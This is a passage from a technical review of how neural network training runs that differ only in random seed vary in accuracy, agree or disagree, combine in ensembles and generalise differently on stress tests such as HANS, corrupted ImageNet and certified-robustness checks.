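The variance formula can also be tested on language models using results from Zhou and colleagues, who report the share of predictions on which pairs of runs agree and the standard deviation of accuracy. The table applies the formula to four of their two-class tasks, using the sizes of the public development sets they tested on. Standard deviations are in percentage points.

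| Task | Test examples | Disagreement | Expected from *d*/(2*n*) | Expected from *e*/(2*n*) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 5.2% | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 3.2% | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 4.0% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| RTE (SuperGLUE version) | 277 | 28.2% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 18.2 |

On the first three tasks, the observed spread is about what independent errors would produce at the measured disagreement rate. The prediction based on the GDE is too large, because these runs disagreed only 0.35 to 0.58 times as often as they erred. The runs all started from the same pretrained network, which may be why they shared so many mistakes. On RTE, the spread is eight times the prediction, so some runs must have been much better than others. Five seeds give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the error in that estimate is far too small to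 explain the RTE result.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a more recent study, found large variation on a bigger test set. It fine-tuned a language model to reason in a language with little training data and scored its models on 1,000 questions, which implies a sampling error of ±3.4 points. Variation between seeds was about twice as large. Independent errors cannot make accuracy vary more between runs than the binomial formula allows, so if the two figures are comparable, these seeds differed in true quality.

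Few studies of current models use enough seeds to separate luck from quality. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive, and three seeds are typical. *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points for one baseline on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and cautions that three runs are too few to establish statistical significance. The variation between seeds can also depend heavily on the training method. In *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026), three runs of a method that optimizes an input image ranged from 68.4% to 83.2% on one task, while two more conventional methods each varied by no more than 1.6 points.

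Language models trained from scratch can also disagree considerably despite similar accuracy. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, except for two runs whose training loss had suddenly spiked. But the models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

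### Many small differences or a few strategies

Jordan's near-zero covariances suggest that runs differ in many small, unrelated ways. If runs instead chose among a few overall strategies, such as recognizing objects by shape or by texture, those with the same strategy would tend to fail on the same images, and their errors would be correlated. Fort and colleagues describe separate runs as reaching different modes, which may suggest a few such strategies, but each network can still be its own mode, meaning a distinct function.

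Fort and colleagues found that all pairs of finished networks were about equally dissimilar, which fits this picture. If two networks differ through thousands of independent random outcomes and disagree on about 5.5% of 10,000 images, that rate should vary by only about 0.2 percentage points from pair to pair. If each network had instead learned one of two strategies, pairs that shared a strategy would disagree less than other pairs.

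Jordan's tests do not rule out all shared strategies, though. Suppose half the runs rely more on shape and half on texture, and each approach helps on some images and hurts on equally many others. The positive and negative covariances would cancel, so the variance of accuracy would not reveal the split. The check of individual pairs could also miss it. If an image's chance of error is 40% under one strategy and 60% under the other, the covariance between two such images is one percentage point, below the two-point threshold. A strategy that only 1% of runs adopt cannot produce a covariance above one point.

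Pairwise tests can also miss dependence among three or more images. Suppose each of three images is misclassified by half the runs, and every run gets either none or exactly two of them wrong. Errors on any two of the images are then independent, but together they determine whether the run gets the third wrong. The tests also use only whether each answer is right, so they miss differences in confidence and in the choice of wrong label. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) keeps some of this information by comparing the raw outputs of two-class networks before they are converted to labels.

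Runs sometimes fall into distinct groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last layers to random values in 80 separate runs, and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, one group of runs scored near 0% because they had not learned the answer format, and another scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing among valid answers. The training loss did not split into groups. When MMLU questions exceeded 20% of the data, or with the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, all runs learned the format. The groups therefore appeared where the model had barely enough capacity or data to learn the skill.

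Such a split would be obvious in Jordan's test, because a network that has not learned the format fails on almost every question. But a split between two ways of solving a task can go undetected on ordinary test data. Zhao and colleagues also trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler rule based on word order. On new sentences where the two rules give different answers, most of the six-layer models trained mainly on text favouring the correct rule scored 100%, but some scored 0%. On sentences like the training examples, both groups could give the same answers, and the difference would not show up in the variance of their accuracy or the covariance of their errors.

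## What the gains of ensembles show about disagreement

Averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks usually gives better predictions than using a single network. This could not happen if the networks always agreed. When averaging helps, the other networks' predictions must correct some of each network's mistakes. The size of the gain is therefore evidence about whether the networks disagree because each has learned something different or because training adds noise to their predictions.

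### The ambiguity decomposition

*Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) gives an exact formula for how much disagreement between networks reduces the error of their averaged prediction. It applies to regression, where a network predicts a number and its error is the squared distance from the target.

Let *t* be the target, *v*ᵢ the prediction of network *i*, and *v̄* the mean prediction. Each network's distance from the target has two parts:

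*v*ᵢ − *t* = (*v*ᵢ − *v̄*) + (*v̄* − *t*)

Squaring both sides produces a cross term, 2(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)(*v̄* − *t*). It vanishes in the average over networks because deviations from a mean add up to zero. What remains is

(*v̄* − *t*)² = mean of (*v*ᵢ − *t*)² − mean of (*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²

The ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus their average spread around the ensemble's prediction. Krogh and Vedelsby call this spread the ambiguity.

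Suppose the target is 1 and two networks predict 0.6 and 1.2. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The mean prediction is 0.9, and each network is 0.3 away from it, so the variance of the predictions is 0.09. The ensemble's squared error is 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, lower than that of either network.

If the networks predict 1.2 and 1.8 instead, they are just as far apart, so averaging still removes 0.09. But their average error is 0.34, so the ensemble's error is 0.25, which is worse than the better network's 0.04. The formula guarantees an improvement only over the average member, and averaging cannot remove an error that the members share.

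The spread does not depend on the target, so it can be measured on unlabeled data. It also sets a minimum for the average member error, because the ensemble's error cannot be negative. Krogh and Vedelsby used the spread to choose training examples for five networks learning a simple square wave. At each step they added the input with the largest spread among 800 random candidates, and the networks learned significantly better than with randomly chosen inputs.

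### From numbers to labels

The formula also applies to classifiers if one scores their probabilities instead of their labels. The Brier score does this by summing, over all classes, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true value, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) show in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that averaging probabilities improves this score by exactly the variance among the members.

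For independent runs, the expected spread within an ensemble of *M* networks is (1 − 1/*M*) times the variance over all possible runs. Two networks should therefore achieve half of the possible gain, five networks 80% and ten networks 90%. Published results allow a test. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, evaluated ensembles of one to ten Inception networks on ImageNet. The last column below extrapolates from their first two Brier scores:

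| Networks | Error rate | Brier score | Brier score expected from the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.317 | |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.294 | |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.280 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.275 | 0.276 |

The match is almost exact. The same calculation gives 0.271 for an unlimited number of networks, so about 15% of a single network's Brier score comes from differences between runs. The other 85% is common to all runs or due to ambiguous images.

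No such formula holds for the error rate, because a label is either right or wrong. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011) cites a proof by Hansen and Salamon (1990) that if networks err independently and each has less than a 50% chance of mislabelling an example, the ensemble's expected error on that example approaches zero as more networks are added. The paper adds that these assumptions rarely hold in practice.

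Runs that differ only in their seed don't always meet the condition that each voter be right more than 50% of the time, because on some inputs most runs are wrong. Once the training data and the input are fixed, separate seeds give independent labels, so a large enough vote almost always returns the most common label. If that label is wrong, the vote is almost certain to be wrong too.

Calibrated votes with two classes show how this affects the gain. If a share *q* of runs votes for the more popular class, the disagreement rate and the error of a single run are both 2*q*(1 − *q*), as in Jiang and colleagues' proof. A large vote errs only when the more popular class is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − *q*:

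| Split of the votes | Disagreement and single-run error | Error of a large vote | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60:40 | 48% | 40% | 8 |
| 75:25 | 37.5% | 25% | 12.5 |
| 90:10 | 18% | 10% | 8 |

Runs disagree most where the vote is evenly split, and there voting gains nothing.

Theisen and colleagues use the disagreement-to-error ratio to predict how much an ensemble reduces error. A vote among many runs changes one run's answer only where that run differs from the most common label, and two random runs disagree at least that often. The vote therefore cannot lower the error rate by more than the disagreement rate. This means the relative reduction in error is at most the ratio, so an ensemble can help only a little when the ratio is near 0. For two classes, if close votes are right at least as often as wrong, the relative reduction is also at least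 the ratio minus one, so an ensemble must help a lot when the ratio is well above 1.

Many image classifiers have ratios near 1, where these limits do little to narrow the possible reduction in error. In the table of calibrated votes, the ratio is 1 in every row, but the relative reduction in error ranges from 0% to 44%.

### Different seeds are enough

Earlier ensemble methods often gave each network different training data. In bagging, each network trains on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set. The sample is as large as the training set but contains only about 63% of its distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave every network all the data and varied only the starting weights and the data order. This was enough for good performance, and bagging made the results worse.

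Their design does not separate starting weights from data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) separated the two for language models and found that varying either one alone gives most of the benefit. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that different sources of randomness lead to about the same amount of disagreement.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an ensemble becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs. They trained networks on MNIST digits and tested them on letters. Larger ensembles spread their probabilities more evenly over the ten digits. The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1.

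Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this advantage under distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. They then compared ensembles of ten ResNets with single networks, several approximate Bayesian methods, and temperature scaling, which rescales a network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data.

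Ensembles were the most accurate method on the distorted images. Most methods were about equally well calibrated under mild distortion, but ensembles were the best calibrated under strong distortion. Temperature scaling worked on ordinary test images but became much less reliable as the distortion increased. On CIFAR-10, ensembles kept improving up to 50 networks, though five networks provided most of the gain. On MNIST, however, one of the Bayesian methods did better than ensembles on strongly shifted digits, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary ones.

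An ensemble of ten has ten times as many weights as one network, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters per layer, and these did no better than the originals under medium or strong distortion. But doubling the filters only about quadruples the number of weights, so the control does not match the size of the ensemble.

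### How runs could learn different features

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) offers a theory of what the members of an ensemble contribute. It starts from the observation that a class can often be recognized by any one of several features. For example, a car can be recognized by its headlights, wheels or windows, but a photograph from the front may hide the wheels.

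Their simplest example has two classes with two features each. In 80% of images both features of the right class are visible, and in the other 20% only one is, with each feature equally likely to be the missing one. Training then proceeds as follows:

1. For each class, the network quickly learns one of the two features. Which one depends on the random starting weights.
2. That feature is enough to classify 90% of the training images, namely all those with both features and half of those with one. Images that the network already classifies confidently have almost no further effect on its weights.
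3. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the other feature. It memorizes them from incidental details instead, and so reaches 100% accuracy on the training set.
4. Memorized details do not help with new images. The network mislabels those that show only the feature it has not learned, and its test accuracy is 90%.

Every run reaches the same accuracy, but different runs fail on different images. For a given class, two runs learn different features half the time, and they then disagree on all images of that class that show only one feature. Their expected disagreement is therefore 10%, equal to their test error.

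Averaging the outputs of several runs combines their features. On an image with one visible feature, the networks that have learned it respond strongly and the others hardly respond, so the average favours the right class. A simple vote would tend towards a tie in this two-class example, because only half of all runs have learned the feature.

Distillation can then transfer the combined features to one network. The theory assumes that images of one class also contain faint features of other classes. For example, a car's headlights may look a little like a cat's eyes. An ensemble that has learned all the features gives the label "cat" a small probability for that image. A network trained to reproduce that probability has to learn the cat-eye feature even if it already classifies every training image correctly.

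Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general result for many classes. If a small share μ of images shows mainly one feature, a single network has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ, while an ensemble, or one network distilled from it, has an error of at most 0.001μ. Distilling one ordinary network into another reduces the error to at most 0.26μ, because two runs together learn about three quarters of the features.

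The proof makes strong assumptions. Each class has exactly two features, each represented by a vector at right angles to all the others, and the labels contain no errors. The network has two layers, the number of classes is very large, and training uses plain gradient descent.

Experiments with larger networks fit the theory in several ways. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-100:

| Network | One run | Ten runs averaged | Ten networks trained jointly | One distilled network | Ten distilled networks averaged |
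|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7% | 76.9% | 68.9% | 73.7% | 75.6% |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 81.8% (four networks) | 83.8% | 84.9% |

Training the sum of ten networks as one large network did not produce the ensemble's gain, so having more weights was not enough. Distillation recovered part of the gain in a single network. Averaging ten distilled networks added little further gain, as expected if each had already learned most of the ensemble's features.

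In another test, Allen-Zhu and Li fed new networks the intermediate features of a fixed, pretrained ResNet. When each network received only an eighth of the 64 feature channels, single-network accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.9%, while ensemble accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.2%. The features are redundant enough that a partial set can classify most images, and ensembling made up for most of the accuracy that each network lost.

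The gain from ensembling also depends on the data. Allen-Zhu and Li generated random inputs from Gaussian distributions and labelled them with another network. Networks trained separately on this data varied more in accuracy than those trained on CIFAR-100, but averaging their outputs did not consistently improve accuracy.

### One larger network instead

If single runs miss features because of how training works, a larger network might learn more of them. Allen-Zhu and Li's own results suggest this. A single ResNet-28-10 reached 81.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100, slightly more than the 81.1% of an ensemble of ten ResNet-28-2s, though it has about 2.5 times as many weights as those ten networks combined.

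Abe and colleagues examined whether averaging several networks and widening a single network improve the same predictions. They compared four averaged ResNet-18s with one wider network that had nearly the same overall score on CIFAR-10. The images on which averaging helped most were largely those on which the wider network also did better. Much of an ensemble's gain is therefore not specific to combining different runs.

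They also questioned the usual explanation for an ensemble's caution on unfamiliar data. In 13 ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, members disagreed more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. But when the individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for both kinds of image. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar data because each network was less certain there.

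Abe and colleagues also find that the relation between performance on ordinary data and performance on shifted data is the same for ensembles as for single networks. This differs from Ovadia and colleagues' result with doubled filters, but the two comparisons are different. Abe and colleagues compare an ensemble with a single network that performs equally well on ordinary data, and a network with doubled filters may not perform as well as an ensemble of ten.

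### Forcing networks to disagree

Making the members as different as possible does not necessarily minimize the ensemble's error. The ambiguity decomposition has two terms, the members' own errors and their spread, and a change that increases the spread can also increase those errors.

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) studied the trade-off between members' diversity and their accuracy in nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers. Encouraging diversity is known to help ensembles of small, weak models, but it often made ensembles of large networks worse. Discouraging diversity was often harmless. Combining different architectures need not weaken the members, but it still meant forgoing the benefit of more accurate ones. The study suggests using more accurate members even if they disagree less.

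A likely reason is that accurate networks already get most inputs right. Extra disagreement on those inputs can only come from making right answers wrong or less confident.

Language models show the same trade-off. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, added a penalty for agreement during training. The spread increased at every model size, but the members' losses also rose, which largely cancelled the benefit.

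### Ensembles of language models

Language models predict the next token, a word or part of a word, and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the token that follows. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine models by averaging their log probabilities and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one. The ensemble's loss is then the average member loss minus a spread that depends only on the members' predictions, so this is the counterpart of Krogh and Vedelsby's formula.

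One study compared pairs and triples of models with single models that had the same total number of parameters or the same training compute. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than the larger single model, although the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. For language models too, averaging is usually not the best use of a fixed parameter or compute budget.

The result is different when training data are scarce. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, repeated several times, with no limit on computation. With carefully tuned weight decay, single models kept improving as they got larger, and the trend suggested a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large one. The estimated limit for ensembles of 300-million-parameter models was 3.34, and an ensemble of three already had a loss below 3.43. Both limits are extrapolations, but the estimate for single models varied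 by at most 0.02 across three seeds.

The best members for a large ensemble were trained for more passes and with weaker weight decay than the best single models, which lowered the ensemble's estimated limit to 3.27. Kim and colleagues suggest that members that overfit more may pick up different aspects of the data. This complicates the advice to use the most accurate members, at least when data are scarce and the ensemble is large.

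They also distilled eight models into one with 300 million parameters. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and beat the estimated limit for single models of any size. A small network could therefore represent most of that improvement, but ordinary training on the same text had not produced one that did.

Ensembles gain less when their members share part of their training. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained several copies of a partly trained model with different data orders, the spread was smaller the later the copies branched. Their fitted formula implies that branching halfway through training removes about 63% of the spread. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed, reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four. Ensembles built from one pretrained model therefore have less disagreement to average away, even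 when the model still makes many mistakes.

Using different models does not remove all shared mistakes either. *Wrong Together* (2026) examined language models that stand in for human users and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all the models. Averaging their outputs cannot remove that shared part.

### Learned features or noise

When an ensemble corrects a run's mistake, the other runs must on balance have favoured the right answer. The training data and procedure therefore tend to produce that answer, and the run missed it by chance. A run can miss it because it did not learn a useful feature that other runs learned, or because random variation in its weights distorted an answer based on the same features.

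Accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose 70% of runs label a photograph of a car correctly and the other 30% label it "truck". The correct runs may use headlights as a feature, while the others use wheels, which are out of view. Or all runs may use the same features, with noise in the weights causing the errors. Either way, a single run is right 70% of the time, two runs disagree at the same rate, and a vote among many runs gives the correct label. If the two explanations match in this way on every image, vote-counting ensembles of any size have the same expected accuracy under both.

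The pattern of mistakes that occur together, as in Jordan's test for shared strategies, is a better clue than distillation to whether an ensemble gains from combining different features or from averaging out noise. Distillation does not distinguish the two, because an ensemble's averaged outputs contain both more features and less noise than those of one run.

Jordan's 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, which had an error of 5.58%, allow a rough check of the two-feature theory. Under the theory, that error means about 11% of test images show only one feature, or about 56 images for each of the 20 features. That gives some 30,000 pairs of images that show the same single feature. Every run would get both images in such a pair right or both wrong, so their errors would coincide 25 percentage points more often than if they were independent. Jordan found only five pairs in the whole test set that deviated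 from independence by more than two points.

The literal version of the theory, with two strong features per class, therefore does not describe those networks. A version with many features, each slightly affecting a few images, could still describe them, but its effect on pairs of images would be hard to distinguish from noise.

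## Stress tests: disagreement on data unlike the training data

Networks that rely on different features still give the same answer when those features indicate the same label, as they usually do on ordinary test data. Suppose nearly every cow in a photo collection stands on grass. A network that recognizes grass will score about as well on that collection as one that recognizes cows, but it will do worse on photos of cows on a beach. In a stress test, researchers train many copies of a network with different seeds, check that the copies do about equally well on ordinary test data, and then test them on inputs where different learned rules lead to different answers.

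A linear model shows one way the seed can matter on such inputs. The model outputs a weighted sum of the input's features. If a feature is zero in every training example, its weight doesn't affect the training loss, so training without weight decay leaves the weight at its random starting value. This makes no difference on ordinary test data, where the feature is also zero, but when the feature is nonzero, the weight changes each run's output by a different random amount.

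### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the added output layer and the order of the training data.

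On 9,815 ordinary test pairs, accuracy across the 100 runs ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. On average, two runs gave different labels to 6.9% of the pairs, about 0.43 times their error rate. All the runs were right on 66% of the pairs, and all were wrong on 5%.

The stress test, HANS, contains pairs on which simple shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. But "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". HANS counts "contradicts" and "neither" as one answer, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows accuracy on five kinds of sentence for which the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer:

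| First sentence contains | Worst run | Best run | Average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same words with subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| A prepositional phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| A relative clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| A conjunction ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists") | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
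| A passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

Every run scored at least 93% overall on sentences where the same shortcut gives the right answer. So a general preference for answering "not implied" cannot easily explain why some runs did much better than others on the sentences in the table. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the runs learned very different representations of syntax.

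On the passives, by contrast, nearly every run failed. Changing the seed produced almost no disagreement because the runs gave the same wrong answer.

Earlier experiments had found large variation on artificial tasks. In one by Weber and colleagues (2018), cited by McCoy and colleagues, 50 models all scored above 99% on ordinary test data but ranged from near 0% to over 90% on a harder set. The BERT result shows that such variation can also occur with natural text, which wasn't designed to leave a rule ambiguous. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can reach many equally good solutions. They suggest reducing the number by using models with stronger built-in biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentences.

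### Whether runs follow different rules

Errors on the swapped sentences were strongly related, whereas Jordan found that a run's error on one ordinary image barely helped predict its errors on others. The average covariance between errors on two swapped sentences equals the variance of true quality, so a standard deviation of 17 points implies a covariance of about 0.17², or 2.9 percentage points. Jordan found a smaller covariance for almost every pair of CIFAR-10 images. A run that gets one swapped sentence right is therefore much more likely to get another right, as expected if each run learned a rule and applied it to the whole construction.

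*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among the 100 networks. One used syntax and did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences, while the other treated sentences roughly as unordered collections of words. According to the same paper, Juneja and colleagues (2022) found essentially the same two groups, in separate basins, when they grouped the networks by the low-loss connections between their weights.

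This links basins to behaviour more closely than the experiments on image classifiers did. The BERT runs started from the same pretrained weights, so a barrier between them is less likely to come from a different order of hidden units.

The scores do not form two tight clusters, though. If every run had scored either 0% or 66% on the swapped sentences, an average of 19% would imply a standard deviation of 30 points. The observed standard deviation was 17, so many runs must have scored somewhere in between. Runs in the same basin may therefore differ considerably in how much they rely on word overlap. Zhao and colleagues' question-forming models are a clearer case of separate rules.

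### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) identifies underspecification as a key reason why trained models fail unexpectedly in use. Underspecification means that many different functions do equally well on the available data. The paper illustrates the problem with a standard epidemic model whose two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only this difference.

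For example, β = 1.2 with *D* = 1 and β = 0.25 with *D* = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The two epidemics look the same early on, but about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak of the first and about 48% at the peak of the second. Which pair of values a fitting procedure returns depends on where its search starts.

Underspecification differs from a conflict between ordinary accuracy and the desired behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The marks carry real information about the label, so the most accurate classifier on such data has to use them, and every good run should share the defect. When a procedure is underspecified, a run could learn the desired rule without losing ordinary accuracy, but accuracy on the ordinary test doesn't show which run has done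 so. Large differences between runs on a stress test are evidence of underspecification, whereas a similar drop in all runs suggests a conflict.

Every run may learn the same shortcut even when a better rule would fit the data equally well, so a shared failure does not prove a conflict. D'Amour and colleagues therefore describe their tests as conservative.

### Corrupted images

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on another image collection, JFT-300M. They tested both on ImageNet pictures with strong artificial corruptions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in percentage points:

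| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

With 50,000 test images, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points on the pixelated pictures, so the observed 2.4 points must come mostly from real differences between the ResNet-50 networks. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test. Its standard deviation was smaller on pixelated pictures but more than twice as large on pictures with altered contrast.

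Ordinary test accuracy did not reliably predict which runs would handle corruptions well, so choosing the run with the best test score would have helped little. A run's success on one corruption also did not reliably predict its success on another.

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a simple network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. For any such network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error but hardly affects another network with different random weights, even though both do equally well on ordinary data. This is a worst case, since the shift targets one network, but it shows that equally good networks can have unrelated weaknesses.

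### Medical images

The evidence from medical imaging is more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect the eye disease diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one.

AUC varied more between runs on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 ordinary test images. A small test set increases the spread by chance, but a difference remained after allowing for sample size (*p* = 0.007). Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed clearly on the new one. A hospital that validated one network and then bought a different camera could not assume that the network's calibration would stay the same.

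Ten networks for classifying skin conditions differed in their accuracy on individual skin types, but most of this variation could have been chance. For each of four skin types, D'Amour and colleagues tested whether accuracy varied more between networks than it would on equally large random groups of images. Only one type gave a low *p*-value, 0.03. Four independent tests would produce at least one value that low by chance about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence, and they call the analysis exploratory.

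In their language experiments, they pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. On ordinary data, the correlation with human scores was between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how strongly each network associated professions with women. The correlation with the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Networks that are almost equally good at judging similarity can differ a lot in their use of gender stereotypes.

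### Sketches and unusual photographs

Jordan also estimated how much true quality varied among the 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on less familiar images:

| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true quality (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new photographs meant to match ImageNet) | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic and other renditions) | 0.181 |
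| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

True quality varied between runs more than seven times as much on sketches as on standard images. With that much variation, a group of 50 networks will typically include two that differ by over one percentage point on sketches. This is far less than the variation on pixelated pictures or swapped sentences, so unfamiliar data do not always produce large differences between runs.

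Networks that classified sketches more accurately were not generally better on other unfamiliar images. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001). The only notable correlation was between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R (R² = 0.14), which both contain many sketch-like pictures. All other pairs had an R² below 0.01. For pairs that include the standard test set, R² could not exceed about 0.08 even if the networks' true qualities were perfectly related, because only about 8% of the variance in standard test scores reflects true quality.

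Jordan connects these results with a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024). For logistic regression, a linear classifier, they found that runs can vary more on inputs outside the range of the training data because the outputs there depend more on the starting weights. The difference between sketches and ImageNet-V2 fits this prediction. But starting weights cannot fully explain the variation in deep networks, because the 100 BERT runs shared nearly all of theirs and still varied widely.

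### Certified robustness

Ordinary test images can also reveal hidden differences between networks if one examines how the networks label slightly altered copies. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that changing each pixel of an image by up to ε cannot change a network's label for it. Certified robustness is the share of images for which the verifier succeeds.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small ResNets on MNIST digits with different seeds and ran a verifier on 100 test images. Accuracy was about 99.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of about 29 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks.

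The choice of ε makes the differences look especially large. Average certified robustness fell from 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008, about 30 points per 0.001. If individual networks decline at a similar rate, a standard deviation of 29 points corresponds to a difference of about 0.001 in the size of change that a network can provably withstand, or roughly a seventh of the ε tested. The networks' safety margins may therefore differ much less than their scores do.

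The score also depends on the verifier. Le and Cao allowed five minutes per image, so a failure can mean either that a harmful change exists or that the verifier ran out of time. Some of the variation may come from how easy each network is to analyse.

To check whether the differences were real, Le and Cao split the images into two halves, as Jordan had done for accuracy. On MNIST, the correlation between the networks' scores on the two halves was about 0.96 or higher, so the networks did differ in certified robustness. On photographs of Mars, where the task is to detect frost, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, and the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points.

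Le and Cao argue against choosing the seed with the highest certified robustness, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune. But a certificate applies to one network. Choosing a network on half of the images would have worked well on the other half for MNIST, but would have been much less reliable for the Mars images.

Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers that propose ways to improve certified robustness. The largest gain was 9.85 points, smaller than the standard deviation they observed, and none of the papers gave confidence intervals. This is a good reason to repeat such experiments with several seeds. The gains may still be real, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, and methods designed for robustness may vary less.

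### Whether disagreement still estimates error

Estimating error from disagreement would be especially useful on unfamiliar data, where labels are often scarce. The disagreement rate provably equals the error rate on any test data for which the networks' votes are calibrated, but votes that are calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated on unfamiliar data.

In the PACS experiment, Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one kind of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the other three. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to test error in most of the 12 pairings of training and test kinds. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Although pretrained networks share features, their disagreement was often closer to test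 error than that of networks trained from random weights.

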